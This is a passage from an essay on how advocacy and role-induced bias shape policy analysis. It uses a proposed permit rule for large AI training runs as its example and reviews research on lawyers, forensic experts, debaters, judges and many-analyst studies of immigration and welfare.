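Under some conditions, a legislator can learn the truth from a single biased source. Suppose a firm that sells monitoring equipment has tested it on ten hidden training runs, and only the firm knows how many the equipment detected. Any score from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If the firm publishes nothing, a trusting legislator might assume the average score of 5. But a firm with a score of 6 or more would then do better to publish, so a sceptical legislator infers that a silent firm scored between 0 and 5, or 2.5 on average. Firms with scores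 of 3, 4 or 5 would then publish too, so a silent firm must have scored 2 or less. If she repeats this reasoning, she eventually treats silence as a score of zero, and every firm with a better score has a reason to publish it.

A legislator can infer from a firm's silence that its equipment tested poorly only if she knows that the firm ran the test, what it wants her to believe and that the score matters. If many firms have never tested their equipment, a firm with a poor result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is generally not sufficient when she isn't.

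Competition can still help a less sophisticated reader if the parties' interests are opposed enough. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who study competition in persuasion, restate this condition by saying that all the information comes out if, whatever the facts are, at least one party wants them known. The equipment firm will publish a high score, and an association of developers will publish a low one if it has access to the results. The condition fails when no party wants a fact known. Suppose a study finds that a cheap requirement to report large training runs would achieve most of what permits would. Campaigners for permits and campaigners against any rule may both prefer to leave that finding out.

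Cost can also keep facts from coming out. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, Emons and Fluet (2016) add a cost of communicating to a model of this kind and find that competing parties typically do not reveal everything. Each party weighs the expense of presenting a fact against its effect on the decision. They also find that the decision-maker may do better by barring one party from reporting. In the debate on permits, small university laboratories might have useful evidence about the costs of the rule but no staff to write it up.

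### Why an employer might hire two advocates

The discussion so far has assumed that the parties already have the facts, but in policy analysis somebody usually has to look for them. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues from incentives for assigning this work to two people with opposite causes, even when a neutral researcher is available. The argument would hold even if nobody's reasoning were biased.

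The value of an advocate's analysis as evidence depends on how the employer rewards the work. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that decisions are easier to verify than information, so an employer may have to base the reward on the decision. Such rewards are already common outside formal contracts, where voters and members often judge politicians and campaigners by the decisions they win and seldom by how thoroughly they looked into the question.

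Suppose a country keeps a register of large training runs, which ministers could replace with permits, abolish or leave alone. There may be evidence for permits, for abolition, for both or for neither. Looking for each kind costs a researcher $10,000 worth of effort and has a 60% chance of success. If the ministers receive evidence on one side only, they make the change it supports. If they receive none, or some on each side, they keep the register.

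They first hire one researcher and promise her $100,000 if they make either change. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. If she looks only for evidence in favour of permits, she has a 60% chance of the bonus. Her expected gain, after the cost of the search, is $50,000.
2. If she looks for both kinds, she earns the bonus only when she finds exactly one. The chance of that is 48%, and she has paid for two searches, so her expected gain falls to $28,000.
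3. She therefore stops after one search. If that search succeeds, a second could only cancel the evidence she already has.

A larger bonus makes the problem worse. At $200,000, one search is worth $110,000 to her and two are worth $76,000. Paying her the same amount when the ministers keep the register doesn't help either, because she could then earn the money without searching.

Now the ministers hire two advocates. One earns $50,000 if they adopt permits, the other earns $50,000 if they abolish the register, and neither earns anything otherwise. If both search, each has a 24% chance of succeeding while the other fails. That chance is worth $12,000, which is more than the search costs, so both search. The ministers get both searches done for an expected $24,000. When evidence is harder to find, the ministers can persuade one researcher to look for both kinds, but she costs more. If each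 search has a 30% chance of success, they would expect to pay her at least $35,000 in all, compared with about $20,000 for two advocates.

The advantage disappears if the ministers can pay for evidence directly. A single researcher paid a fixed fee for each sound piece of evidence, whichever side it supports, would look for evidence on both sides. An academic whose colleagues admire thorough work has a similar incentive. The model therefore supports the use of advocates more strongly in ministries and campaigns than in university departments.

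The example also assumes that nobody hides what they find. Suppose the advocate for abolition finds evidence that permits would work and withholds it, while the advocate for permits finds nothing. The ministers then keep the register, although a neutral researcher with the same evidence might have shared it. Competition between advocates can therefore leave existing policy in place too often.

Beniers and colleagues show that timing also affects how much the employer must pay. If both advocates search at once over a long period and one finds evidence early, the other can hope only to preserve the status quo, so the employer must pay something for that outcome as well. If one advocate searches first, the employer can set the second advocate's reward according to what the first one found. Many European governments draw up their budgets in this order, with spending ministries making their case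 before the finance ministry looks for cuts. However, searching in turn either delays the decision or gives each side less time to search.

A single adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker can provide some of the same benefits. In Che and Kartik (2009), *Opinions as Incentives*, the adviser shares the decision-maker's goals but starts from a different prior belief. When their priors are further apart, the adviser works harder to find evidence, partly to persuade, but passes on less of it. A legislator who doubts that regulators can detect hidden runs might get more research from an adviser who is confident that they can, but she would have more reason to ask what the adviser had left out.

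Two advocates are also less useful when one has far more money than the other. Suppose both sides have equally good evidence to find, but the opponents of permits have a 90% chance of finding theirs and the supporters have a 30% chance. The legislator will see only the opponents' evidence 63% of the time and only the supporters' 3% of the time. If she knows how unequal the budgets are, she can infer little from the supporters' failure to produce anything. If she doesn't know this, she will usually side with the richer party.

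### Reasoning as argument between people

Mercier and Sperber make a psychological case for advocacy. They propose that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others with arguments and judge the arguments they hear. Someone trying to persuade has little use for arguments against her own view, so Mercier and Sperber expect people to be biased when they produce arguments. They expect people to be much better at judging arguments, because a listener gains by telling good ones from bad.

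Much of their evidence concerns the four-card logic puzzle that Dawson and colleagues used. They report that about 10% of people solve the standard version alone, while the success rate reached 80% among groups that discussed it. According to transcripts of the discussions, most participants changed their answer only when someone had convinced them it was wrong, rather than just deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. In other tasks, groups in which no member started with the right answer have found it by combining the parts that each had right. People also find objections more easily to other people's views. In one study of mock jurors, nearly all the participants could argue against an alternative to the verdict they had reached.

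This is more hopeful than MacCoun's remark that one person with the right answer rarely persuades a group without support. The difference may depend partly on the kind of problem. Mercier and Sperber say that "truth wins" when someone can demonstrate the answer. For other problems they claim only that good arguments should win, which is not always enough. Some links of the permit rule can nearly be demonstrated. If two analysts disagree about whether a monitoring method can find a hidden run, someone can hide one and test the method. But nobody can demonstrate what a foreign government would do five years after the rule came into force.

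The value of an advocate's analysis also depends on who hears it. Mercier and Sperber found that people judge arguments well when they have no opinion to defend. People who do have one treat the other side's arguments from the start as something to rebut. A committee of legislators who have already announced how they will vote is therefore a poor judge, however good the advocates are. When all the members of a group agree, they add reasons for their shared view and nobody criticises those reasons, so the group becomes more confident. In adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on a test in advance to keep the criticism and make it less likely that either side will explain away the result.

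In a published reply, *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), the psychologist Evans accepts that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument, but maintains that people then came to use it for reflection and important decisions. The case for advocates depends on whether people judge arguments better than they produce them, not on why reasoning evolved. Experiments on lawyers and debaters can test part of this directly.

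A one-sided search can also be useful to a field. Mercier and Sperber suggest that motivated reasoning may have driven Darwin to work out every consequence of natural selection, but they ask how many people, for each Darwin, have been as devoted to a wrong idea. A committed supporter of permits may find a way to detect hidden runs after a neutral analyst would have given up, but other people then have to test whether it works.

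### Experts who present themselves as neutral

All these arguments for advocacy are strongest when the audience knows who the advocates are. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes four roles an expert can take in a policy debate. On the permit rule, a pure scientist would publish research on how much electricity training runs use and leave others to apply it. A science arbiter would answer legislators' factual questions, such as how many hidden runs a given method would find. An issue advocate would argue for or against permits, and so try to narrow the choice. An honest broker of policy alternatives would set out the full range of options, perhaps including liability law and a simple duty to report, and say what each would probably lead to.

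Like MacCoun, Pielke accepts advocacy when it is open. He criticizes what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert claims to be reporting only the science while using it to promote a particular policy. For example, an analyst acting as a science arbiter might testify that "the evidence shows permits are needed" when the evidence concerns only detection and the rest is her own view about costs and risks. The effect on the audience is the same whether or not she intends to deceive them.

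In the table, a legislator who mistakes a supporter for a neutral analyst raises her probability to 80% after a favourable report, when she should raise it only to 58%. If she then learns that half of the analysts who call themselves neutral are really supporters, but can't tell which, a favourable report from any of them should raise her probability only to 66%. The honest analysts therefore lose much of their influence as well.

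An honest broker has to be selective too, since nobody can list every possible policy, and the selection may reflect the broker's own preferences. But a list of options is easier to check than a claim to be neutral. The legislator can show it to a supporter and an opponent of permits and ask each what is missing.

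## Experiments on lawyers, judges, debaters and officials

A legislator will get most of her reports on the permit rule from professionals, whose training might protect them against bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, cites research in which practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases leaned towards their own side. But lawyers have some choice over the cases they take, so they may have believed in their clients before working for them, rather than as a result of it.

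An experimenter can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to sides. The two groups will then start with the same beliefs on average, so any later difference larger than chance must come from the assignment. Spamann points out that this can reveal a bias even when nobody knows the right answer. If lawyers on one side give a claim a 70% chance and lawyers on the other give it 40%, they can't both be right. The comparison doesn't show which group is wrong, and one may have no bias.

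### Law students after 40 minutes

Spamann ran his experiment as a class exercise in a company law course he taught at two leading American law schools. Between 2016 and 2019, 391 students took part, in groups of three. They argued a real insider-trading case, *United States v. Newman*, as if before the Supreme Court. One student in each group represented the government, one represented the defendant and one played a justice. In five of the six semesters, students learned their roles in class, spent 15 to 30 minutes reading about 1,200 words on the case and then argued it for ten minutes. Afterwards Spamann asked them in an anonymous survey who would win.

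Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. The justices were in between, at 40%. The gap between the two sides was 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11, and it was in the same direction in all six semesters. In one semester the students had known their roles for five days, and the gap was almost the same, at 29 points. This suggests that most of the bias appears early, but it is weak evidence about the effect of time, because Spamann did not choose at random who got the extra time and those students also had much more to read.

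Bias in only some of the students could produce a 30-point gap. It would appear if three in ten predicted a win for whichever side they had argued and the other seven would have given the same answer in either role.

The students made their predictions after arguing the case, whereas a lawyer usually has to advise her client before the argument begins. Spamann thinks that arguing probably distorted how the students saw the case, and that they might have been more neutral if they had studied it before learning their roles. If a ministry asks an analyst for a forecast after she has spent a year defending the permit rule in public, she is in much the same position as the students.

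Spamann avoids calling this effect motivated reasoning. Earlier experiments found that the bias continued after people had given up their role and no longer had any reason to favour their side. One explanation is that people fit the evidence into a coherent story while they have the role and keep the story afterwards. If so, a campaigner who moves to a neutral post may keep her old estimates, even if she no longer cares whether the rule passes.

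### Lawyers who had not yet argued

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, tested whether having a reason to argue is enough to bias people before they do so. They ran ten experiments with 3,104 participants. The first eight used people recruited online, and the last two used professional lawyers.

In the sixth experiment, participants expected to make an advertisement about another player, known as dm88, who was standing in a mock election. Some were dm88's campaign managers and would earn $5 if dm88 won, while others were the opposing candidate and would earn $5 if dm88 lost. Before making the advertisement, they did a task that the experimenters presented as unrelated. They saw how dm88 had marked some quiz answers, sometimes dishonestly, and could pay up to five cents for each honest report of a mistake or deduct up to five cents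 for each dishonest one. On average, campaign managers paid 4.1 cents and deducted 3.0 cents, while opponents paid 3.6 cents and deducted 4.2 cents.

The opponents may simply have disliked a rival, but the lawyers in the ninth experiment had no such reason for bias. They read about a chemical company that was suing a former employee, Harrison West, for publishing its trade secrets in a book. Some of the 200 lawyers imagined that West had hired them, and the rest imagined that the company had. They wrote a few sentences about what they would find fulfilling in the work, but never argued the case. They then judged whether each of five good deeds, such as returning extra change to a cashier, and five bad ones, such as stealing a bicycle, reflected West's "true self", meaning his deepest character.

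Each side tended to think that the deeds that suited its case showed what West was really like. West's lawyers attributed an average of 3.4 of the good deeds and 2.4 of the bad ones to his true self, while the company's lawyers attributed 2.5 of the good and 3.2 of the bad.

Judging a man's character is very different from analyzing how a permit rule works, and character is a vague idea that people can easily adjust to suit themselves. But Melnikoff and Strohminger also found effects on beliefs about guilt and punishment. The exclusions are a separate concern. According to Melnikoff (2020), *Reporting Summary*, a form published with the article, the researchers excluded 593 people, or 16% of the total, for failing attention checks. Some of these checks came after people had learned their roles, so if one role was harder to follow than the other, the two groups may no longer have been quite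 alike.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

American courts often hear from psychologists and psychiatrists who assess how dangerous an offender is. Either side may hire these experts, but the law generally presumes that they will be impartial. Records from real cases show that experts tend to favour the side that hired them, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that these records cannot show why. For example, prosecutors may look for experts who always give high risk scores and would do so whichever side hired them.

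In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same case files. They deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores than the defence group.

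The largest difference that Murrie and colleagues found between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, and the typical difference was smaller. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

The experts used the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist that relies on clinical judgement, and the Static-99R, a more structured rating scale. The effect was stronger on the PCL-R, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. This fits the evidence that people's wishes affect their conclusions more when the facts are unclear. On the permit rule, an analyst's side will probably affect her forecast of how developers will respond more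 than it affects her calculation of how many inspectors the office needs.

### Debaters at international competitions

Competitive debaters care a great deal about persuading people, whereas students in a classroom and online workers have little at stake and the forensic experts were scoring files for a fee. Debating competitions also already assign debaters to sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. In each round the debaters learned the topic and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then debated for about an hour. The topics included free movement within the European Union and the regulation of large technology companies. The debaters filled in one survey just before speaking and another just afterwards.

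The surveys had three parts. First, debaters gave the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would support one side. One statement about free movement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought Europe's passport-free area did their country more harm than good. Second, debaters gave the probability that the proposition, the side in favour of the motion, would win most of the other debates on the same topic. This excluded their own debate, so it measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own debating. Third, they divided money between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side. The first two parts offered a cash prize, which debaters were more likely to win if they reported their real beliefs.

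The table shows how much further the proposition's debaters leaned towards their own side than the opposition's debaters did.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that favour the proposition (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Chance that the proposition wins elsewhere (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (nine steps) | 0.1, no clear effect | 0.2 |

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups held the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by seven points. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly change this gap. The apparent rise in the second row comes partly from a change in who answered, because only debaters at the two online competitions gave this figure after the debate, and their gap before the debate was 6.9.

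The debaters did take in the other side's arguments, and could list 25% more of them after an online debate than before it. Debating also reduced political disagreement about the facts. Before the debates, people whose politics matched the proposition were more inclined to believe the facts that helped it, by 4.6 points, and afterwards the gap was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people keep having to argue for their views. All the debaters had a reason to defend their assigned side, but many were arguing against their own politics and had no reason in the debate to defend their own views.

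These effects are much smaller than those in the laboratory. Averaged over the three measures, the gap before the debates was 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average of 0.87 in seven earlier experiments. On the factual questions the gap was 0.26, so a randomly chosen proposition debater would lean further towards the proposition than a randomly chosen opponent about 57% of the time. Schwardmann and colleagues think journals may have preferred studies with large effects, and laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people are easy to sway. When other researchers repeated one of the best-known laboratory studies, they found effects about half as large.

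The size of the effect also varied by topic. The gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average when the topic was whether to use private military companies against terrorism. Topics with a large gap on one measure often had a small gap on another, so the average from these debates is not a reliable forecast for the permit rule. Debaters also change sides from round to round, whereas a policy analyst may defend one position for years. This could make the analyst's bias larger, but the experiment did not test it.

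Part of the effect arose because the debaters spent more effort on arguments for their own side and then didn't allow for this when they judged the facts. Debaters may also be rewarded for believing their own case, since the judges gave higher scores to those whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side. An organisation that promotes its most persuasive analysts may therefore end up promoting those who most believe their own case.

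### Reminders, rewards and experience

In his last two semesters, Spamann tested whether reminding students to be neutral would reduce the bias. Before the survey, half of them saw a message saying that they had been advocates but that he now wanted their opinion as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw the message, compared with 31 among students in any semester who had learned their role in class and saw no message. That difference could easily be due to chance. The reminder did not come close to removing the bias in this sample, but the margin of error on the 26 is itself 26 points, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful effect.

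The message did change some answers. In those two semesters, 42% of the students who saw it predicted a government win, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Spamann suggests the call for neutrality may have pushed students towards treating the case as evenly balanced. If so, a ministry that tells its analysts to be neutral might get reports that look more balanced, while the analysts who support a policy and those who oppose it remain as far apart as before.

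Melnikoff and Strohminger gave a stronger warning in one of their experiments, telling participants that their role as prosecutor or defence lawyer might bias them and that they could win the game only by judging the accused man accurately. They concluded from all ten experiments together that people cannot control the bias.

Larger prizes did not clearly reduce bias either. At the two online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues offered a prize of €5 on some questions and €50 on others. On the factual questions, the gap was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. On the chance of winning elsewhere, it fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the larger prize caused the drop. In any case, bias reduced the debaters' chance of winning the prize only slightly. They had about a 65% chance, compared with 69% for the competition's judges,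 who answered the same questions without a side to defend.

In their final experiment, Melnikoff and Strohminger held a lottery with a $200 prize for lawyers who correctly guessed whether West had stolen the secrets. The two sides still disagreed about West's character, but less than in the ninth experiment. The gap between them in the number of good deeds minus bad ones that lawyers attributed to his true self fell from 1.6 to 0.7. The prize may have reduced the disagreement, but these lawyers were different people from those in the ninth experiment and read a longer account of the law, and the prize was for a guess about the theft, not about West's character.

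People can also know about the bias and still have it. Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively. By contrast, when Schwardmann and colleagues asked judges at the online debating competitions to predict the gaps, the judges predicted 10.5 points on the factual questions (the actual gap was 7.8) and 7.7 on the chance of winning elsewhere (the actual gap was 7.2). Many of these judges were experienced debaters themselves, so people who show the effect evidently often know about it.

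The gap on the factual questions was smaller among more experienced debaters, at about 4 points for those with more than the median number of years in debating and about 10 for those with less. Experience made no difference to the gap on the chance of winning elsewhere. More experienced debaters may have learned to separate whether a claim is true from whether it helps them, without learning to judge how strong their case is. It may also be that people who are better at this are the ones who stay in debating. In some other experiments, more demanding exercises, such as writing down the weaknesses of one's own case, have worked better than reminders.

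### Judges and their politics

The people in these experiments were assigned a side, but many professionals bring their own political views to their work. About three-quarters of Americans think that judges' politics influence their rulings, and many researchers have agreed. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) considered the evidence for this poor. Studies of real rulings cover only the disputes that people choose to take to court. It is also hard in these studies to separate a judge's partisanship from the moral judgements that the law itself sometimes requires. Most experiments had tested members of the public or students, who lack the training that might make a difference.

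Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment on 253 sitting state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They measured people's values with four statements, such as "The government should stop telling people how to live their lives." The answers placed each person on two scales, one from support for clear social ranks to support for equality, and the other from individual to collective responsibility. Everyone then worked on statutory interpretation problems designed to provoke political bias in people without legal training. They also answered questions about risks such as climate change and legal marijuana.

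Members of the public interpreted the statutes in line with their values, but the judges did not, and judges with very different values tended to reach the same answers. The lawyers showed no effect of their values either. The law students were only modestly less biased than the public, although all had completed at least one semester.

On climate change and marijuana, the judges disagreed along the same lines as everyone else. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from political bias only when they are reasoning about law. They explain this with what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". Through long practice, lawyers and judges learn to recognise what type of case they have and which of its features matter, much as a chess master sees at once which positions are strong. They focus on the features that matter rather than the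 ones that provoke political feeling.

Another possibility is that judges think more carefully than the public. In a separate study cited by Kahan and colleagues, judges averaged 1.23 on a short test of whether people question answers that look obvious, compared with about 0.65 for the public. However, careful thinking does not seem to reduce political bias by itself. In earlier research that Kahan and colleagues also cite, members of the public who scored well on such tests were more divided by their values on subjects like climate change than low scorers were.

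The judges in the experiment were volunteers, recruited mostly through judicial conferences, and judges who care about neutrality may have been more willing to take part. The professional groups were also not randomly assigned. Lawyers are older than students and have stayed in the profession, so experience may not explain all of the difference between their results.

Lawyers resisted bias in Kahan and colleagues' experiment but not in those of Melnikoff and Strohminger. One likely reason is that Kahan and colleagues gave them no client and asked them only to decide what a statute meant, as a judge would. Another is that Melnikoff and Strohminger asked whether a man's good deeds reveal his true self, which isn't a legal question, so the lawyers' training may not have helped. A ministry should worry about who pays its analysts if the client matters most, and about analysts who go beyond their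 field if the subject matters most.

The second danger is serious in the analysis of a policy mechanism, because the mechanism's links belong to different fields. An engineer who has spent years measuring data centres' electricity use may judge the evidence on detection well, whatever she thinks of permits. But she has no comparable experience of how legislatures amend bills or how companies respond to fines, so on those links she may be as swayed by her politics as anyone else. For some links, perhaps nobody has the necessary experience. According to Kahan and colleagues, experts develop reliable judgement by reviewing their successes and failures, which no one can do for a type of rule that no government has yet tried.

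### Different priors without a motive

Many experiments on political bias show that people who already disagree rate the same evidence differently. The main objection to these experiments is that different priors can produce this result without any motivated reasoning. Two people who reason correctly from different priors can reach different beliefs from evidence they both accept, and they can also disagree about how good the evidence is.

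Suppose a new study reports that a method for finding hidden training runs works. Beforehand, a supporter of permits thought there was an 80% chance that the method worked, and an opponent thought there was a 20% chance. They agree that 70% of such studies are sound, and that a sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time. How likely should each of them think it is that this study is sound?

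1. For the supporter, a sound study had a 74% chance of reporting success (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A flawed one had a 50% chance. After seeing the result, he should think it 78% likely that the study is sound.
2. For the opponent, a sound study had only a 26% chance of reporting success (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). She should now think it 55% likely that the study is sound.

If the study had reported failure, the two figures would have been reversed. Lord, Ross and Lepper found the same pattern among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. It can arise without any wish for a particular answer. A person who trusts a thermometer less after it shows 60°C in a cool room is reasoning in the same way.

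In the example, the opponent may doubt the study, but the objection does not excuse her from changing her mind about the method. She and the supporter agree on how studies behave, so for both of them the result is 3.5 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. The supporter's confidence that the method works should therefore rise from 80% to 93%, and the opponent's from 20% to 47%. If the opponent first marks the study down to 55% and then uses that figure to decide how much it should move her, she reaches only 39%, because she has counted her prior twice. Her prior cannot explain staying near 20%, unless she also had a lower opinion of such studies in general.

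The simplest answer to the objection is random assignment, which gives both groups the same priors on average. The experiments on law students, lawyers, forensic experts and debaters used it, so the objection does not apply to them. It does not apply to Thaler's test either, because people's priors gave them no reason to trust one message more than another. The judges in the experiment by Kahan and colleagues had different values but read the statutes in the same way, so there is no difference for priors to explain. Members of the public did read the statutes differently, and some of that difference could have come from what they already believed.

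Experimenters can also set a problem with one right answer. They could show officials an invented table like this one and ask whether accidents were more likely to fall in regions with permits or in regions without them.

| | Accidents fell | Accidents rose |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with permits | 60 | 20 |
| Regions without permits | 25 | 5 |

Accidents fell in 83% of the regions without permits and in 75% of those with them, but permits can seem to do better because 60 is much larger than 25. For half of the officials, chosen at random, the experimenter would swap the labels on the two rows, so that the same numbers favoured permits. If supporters and opponents of permits each found the right answer more often when it suited them, their priors could not justify this, because the question is about what the table shows and not about whether permits work.

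Tests of this kind can also examine motivated numeracy, the idea that people who are good with numbers use the skill mainly when the easy answer is unwelcome. If the idea is right, the gap in accuracy between tables whose correct answers are welcome and those whose correct answers are unwelcome should be widest among the officials who are best at arithmetic. Greater disagreement among skilled people about climate change or permits is weaker evidence, since they may also have read more, and from different sources.

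Swapping the labels on a table does not separate desire from expectation. If the table at first seems to show that permits work, a supporter who expected that result may accept it because it looks right, while an opponent who is surprised by it may check the percentages. This expectation bias would produce the same pattern of answers as desire would.

The debaters were assigned sides at random, so the assignment must have changed what they believed, but not necessarily because they wanted their side to be right. They may have honestly misjudged the facts after spending 15 minutes thinking mostly about one side's arguments.

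## What happens when analysts with different views get the same data

The experiments on lawyers and debaters measured what people came to believe, but the participants didn't analyse any data. In earlier experiments on researchers, the researchers mostly judged a study that someone else had finished. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes one in which Finseraas and colleagues showed Norwegian researchers a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. Everyone saw the same research design, and only the conclusion differed. Those who saw a conclusion that suited left-liberal views rated the design more highly. The experiment does not show what researchers do when they have to choose the data and the statistical model themselves.

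In a many-analyst study, independent teams answer the same question with the same data, so any differences between their answers must come from what the teams did. The first such study produced 29 analyses of whether football referees treat players with darker skin differently, with results that ranged from modestly negative to strongly positive. A later, larger study also recorded the researchers' political views beforehand. Whether those views affected the results is now in dispute.

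### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test a well-known social science hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Nearly half of the researchers were sociologists, a quarter were political scientists, and 83% had taught courses on data analysis. All the teams received surveys, carried out in 31 mostly rich countries between 1985 and 2016, that asked whether the government should provide such things as health care, housing and jobs. They also received figures for immigrants' share of each country's population (the stock) and the net change in their number (the flow).

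Each team first reproduced part of an earlier study by Brady and Finnigan, which had mostly found no effect. The team then designed what it considered the best test of the hypothesis and submitted a plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to publish.

Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates. Just over half of these were not statistically significant, which means that chance could easily have produced them if immigration had no effect. A quarter were significant and negative, and 17% were significant and positive. The teams also gave 89 verdicts in words, since some judged the stock and the flow of immigrants separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these verdicts, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

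Breznau and colleagues then looked for the causes of this spread. They recorded 107 features that at least three teams had in common, from the choice of countries to the software, and measured how much of the variation these features could explain. The design of the analysis explained 2.6%, and the researchers' own characteristics explained at most 1.2%. These characteristics included statistical skill, knowledge of the subject, attitudes to immigration and belief in the hypothesis, and none had a statistically significant association with the results. About 95% of the variation remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues concluded that most of the spread comes from many small decisions that differ between researchers for no identifiable reason. Published findings would then be more uncertain than they look, even when nobody has a motive to distort them.

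Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, finds the spread less alarming. The teams could use six survey questions and at least two measures of immigration, so a team that ran one model for each combination already had 12 estimates. Engzell would have been surprised if these had all agreed, since immigration may really affect support for pensions differently from support for public housing. He adds that the 174 estimates in Brady and Finnigan's original paper cover a similarly broad range. Most of the teams' estimates also lie close to zero, so the exercise could count as a successful replication of the original result. Breznau and Rinke (2023) responded in *Reply to Engzell: Maybe in plain sight but out of focus*.

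Engzell's point about variation within teams also affects how to read the 1.2% figure. A team's members and their views are the same for all of its estimates, so those views can explain only differences between teams, not differences among one team's estimates. The share of total variation explained by views can also be small even when there is a large gap between the estimates of people at opposite extremes, if few people are at one of those extremes.

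### The researchers' views on immigration

In January 2026 Breznau and George Borjas, of Harvard, published a new analysis of the same data. Before the teams began work, each researcher had said how their country's immigration laws should change, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Borjas and Breznau classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half of its members answered 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one member answered 1 or 2 (nobody answered 0). They put the two teams that met both conditions in the pro-immigration group. Although one member's answer could be enough to class a team as anti-immigration, only nine teams were in that group, compared with 31 pro-immigration teams and 31 moderate ones.

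Borjas and Breznau describe each estimate as the change in the probability that someone supports government programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of 0.05 would mean that support rises by five percentage points. The table uses figures from Borjas and Breznau (2026), *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. Large estimates are those in the top or bottom tenth of all 1,253.

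| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Number of estimates | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Large and significant negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Large and significant positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The averages are in the order that ideological bias would produce, but they differ little. The groups differ more in how often they reported a large negative effect. But 11.9% of 134 estimates is only about 16, and some teams submitted dozens of models, so one or two teams could have produced most of those 16.

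The gap becomes much larger when Borjas and Breznau weight each team equally and adjust for its size and its members' statistical skill, experience with the subject and academic disciplines. After these adjustments, the anti-immigration teams' estimates were 0.057 below those of the moderate teams, and the pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.027 above them. The gap between the two extremes was 0.085, with a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. This equals the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. If immigrants' share of a country's population rose from 10% to 11%, the two groups' estimates of the change in support for welfare would differ by 8.5 percentage points on average.

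The researchers had also said whether they believed the hypothesis, which helps separate what they wanted from what they expected. Their beliefs were almost unrelated to their views on immigration law, with a correlation of −0.08. When Borjas and Breznau controlled for these beliefs, the gap hardly changed, and the beliefs had no significant association with the size of the estimates. If the gap is real, it seems to come from what researchers favoured rather than what they expected. But this is a weak test of expectation because the researchers' beliefs varied little, with 92% giving one of two neighbouring answers, either that immigration has no effect or that it "somewhat reduces" support.

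It is also uncertain which result each side wanted. Borjas and Breznau assume that supporters of immigration would welcome a finding that it raises support for welfare, because social scientists see such support as a sign of social cohesion. A reader commenting on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* objects that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might weaken support for welfare. That is probably a minority view among sociologists, but the researchers were asked about immigration laws, not about the result they hoped for.

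### Why a control can hide an effect

Breznau co-wrote both papers, which used the same experiment. Borjas and Breznau attribute the different conclusions to a statistical choice in the 2022 paper. Its main model included the researchers' views alongside many features of their analyses, so it compared researchers who held different views but had analyzed the data in similar ways.

This can hide an effect. Suppose a ministry gives 20 analysts the same records and asks how far permit rules reduced accidents in another industry. Ten support permits and ten oppose them. The records contain two counts of accidents. Firms' reports show a 10% fall, and hospital admissions show no change.

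| | Used firms' reports | Used hospital admissions | Average estimate of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 supporters | 8 | 2 | 8% |
| 10 opponents | 2 | 8 | 2% |

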